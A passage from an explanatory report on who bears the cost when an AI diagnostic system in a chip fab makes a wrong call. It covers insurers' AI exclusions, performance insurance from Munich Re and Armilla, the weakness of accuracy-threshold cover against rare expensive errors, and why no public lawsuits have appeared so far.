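Berkley's exclusion could do more harm, and the manufacturer might not know about it. A small software vendor may be able to pay a large claim only because it has professional liability insurance. If that policy excludes AI, a manufacturer whose contract caps liability at €2 million can recover only what the vendor can pay from its own funds, up to that cap. A buyer should therefore ask for the vendor's insurance policy as well as its contract.

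Nobody knows yet how common the exclusions will become. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to adopt them quickly in some form, though she thinks some may hesitate because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive, or may prefer to charge an extra premium for the risk. Most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, and a think tank warned that this could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). In Britain, some insurers are instead adding wording that expressly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

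### Insuring a model's performance

A few insurers insure against the risk that an AI system doesn't perform as promised. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018. A vendor can use it to back a guarantee to its customers, and a company can insure a model it runs itself. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla arranged a similar product with insurers at Lloyd's of London. The product pays if a model's performance degrades.

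Before they set a price, these insurers examine how the developers built and tested the model, and how well it does on data it hasn't seen. They then agree with the customer on a measure of performance and a threshold. To make a claim, the customer has to show from its records that performance fell below the threshold. A fab with a record from parallel running, including the results after maintenance, already has much of what an insurer would ask for. If a fab measures few lots, it would have trouble with both the application and the claim, because it couldn't show how often the model was wrong.

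A policy like this might still pay nothing for the wafers from chamber B. Suppose it covers the software's diagnoses of alarms and pays out if fewer than 95% are correct in a quarter. If the software makes 400 diagnoses that quarter and eight are wrong, its accuracy is 98% and the policy pays nothing, even if one of the errors cost €2 million. With 30 wrong diagnoses, accuracy would fall to 92.5% and the policy would pay, even if each error had taken up only an hour of a technician's time.

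Accuracy warranties have the same problem, since they also depend on an average, while a fab's losses tend to come from a few expensive mistakes. The fab could ask the insurer to weight each error by the value of the wafers at risk, or to cover specific events, such as a leak that the system diagnoses as a sensor fault. The insurer would have little loss history to use in pricing this cover, so it would probably be expensive or have a low limit.

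Updates also make a model harder to insure, because an insurer that has assessed one version may not want to cover the next without seeing new tests. If a plant retrains its model as often as Merck did in its best tests, the insurer would have to assess the updating procedure instead of each version.

### What the customer bears

The fab scrapped the wafers before shipping them, so the customer received no bad chips but has to wait for replacements. That can take over two months if the fab starts again from bare wafers. If the customer's own production stops in the meantime, it could lose far more than €2 million. Whether it can recover any of that depends on its supply contract. Chipmakers commonly limit their liability for delays, just as software vendors limit theirs for errors.

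After the photoresist incident, TSMC agreed on replacement and delivery schedules with each affected customer. It didn't mention compensating them in its statement. A large customer may get a discount or priority on later orders without going to court, but such arrangements rarely become public. Small customers have less influence and may have to wait.

If the manufacturer had shipped chips with the thin film, the customer could have demanded replacements and perhaps the cost of a recall. The manufacturer might then have needed to claim on its liability insurance, and the wording of the policy's AI exclusions would have mattered.

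### No public case so far

There appears to be no public lawsuit or settlement over an AI recommendation that spoiled a production run. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found 137% more AI lawsuits overall in 2025 than in 2024. But McMullin says most so far have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or statements to investors. She also knows of no leading case on how courts will interpret the new insurance exclusions.

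There may have been losses despite the lack of cases. A manufacturer that sued its software vendor would have to show the court, and possibly its competitors, how its process went wrong. With liability capped at €200,000, its legal fees could easily exceed the amount it recovered. It may also need the vendor's help to repair the model. Most such disputes will therefore probably end in a private agreement, perhaps with a discount on next year's licence.
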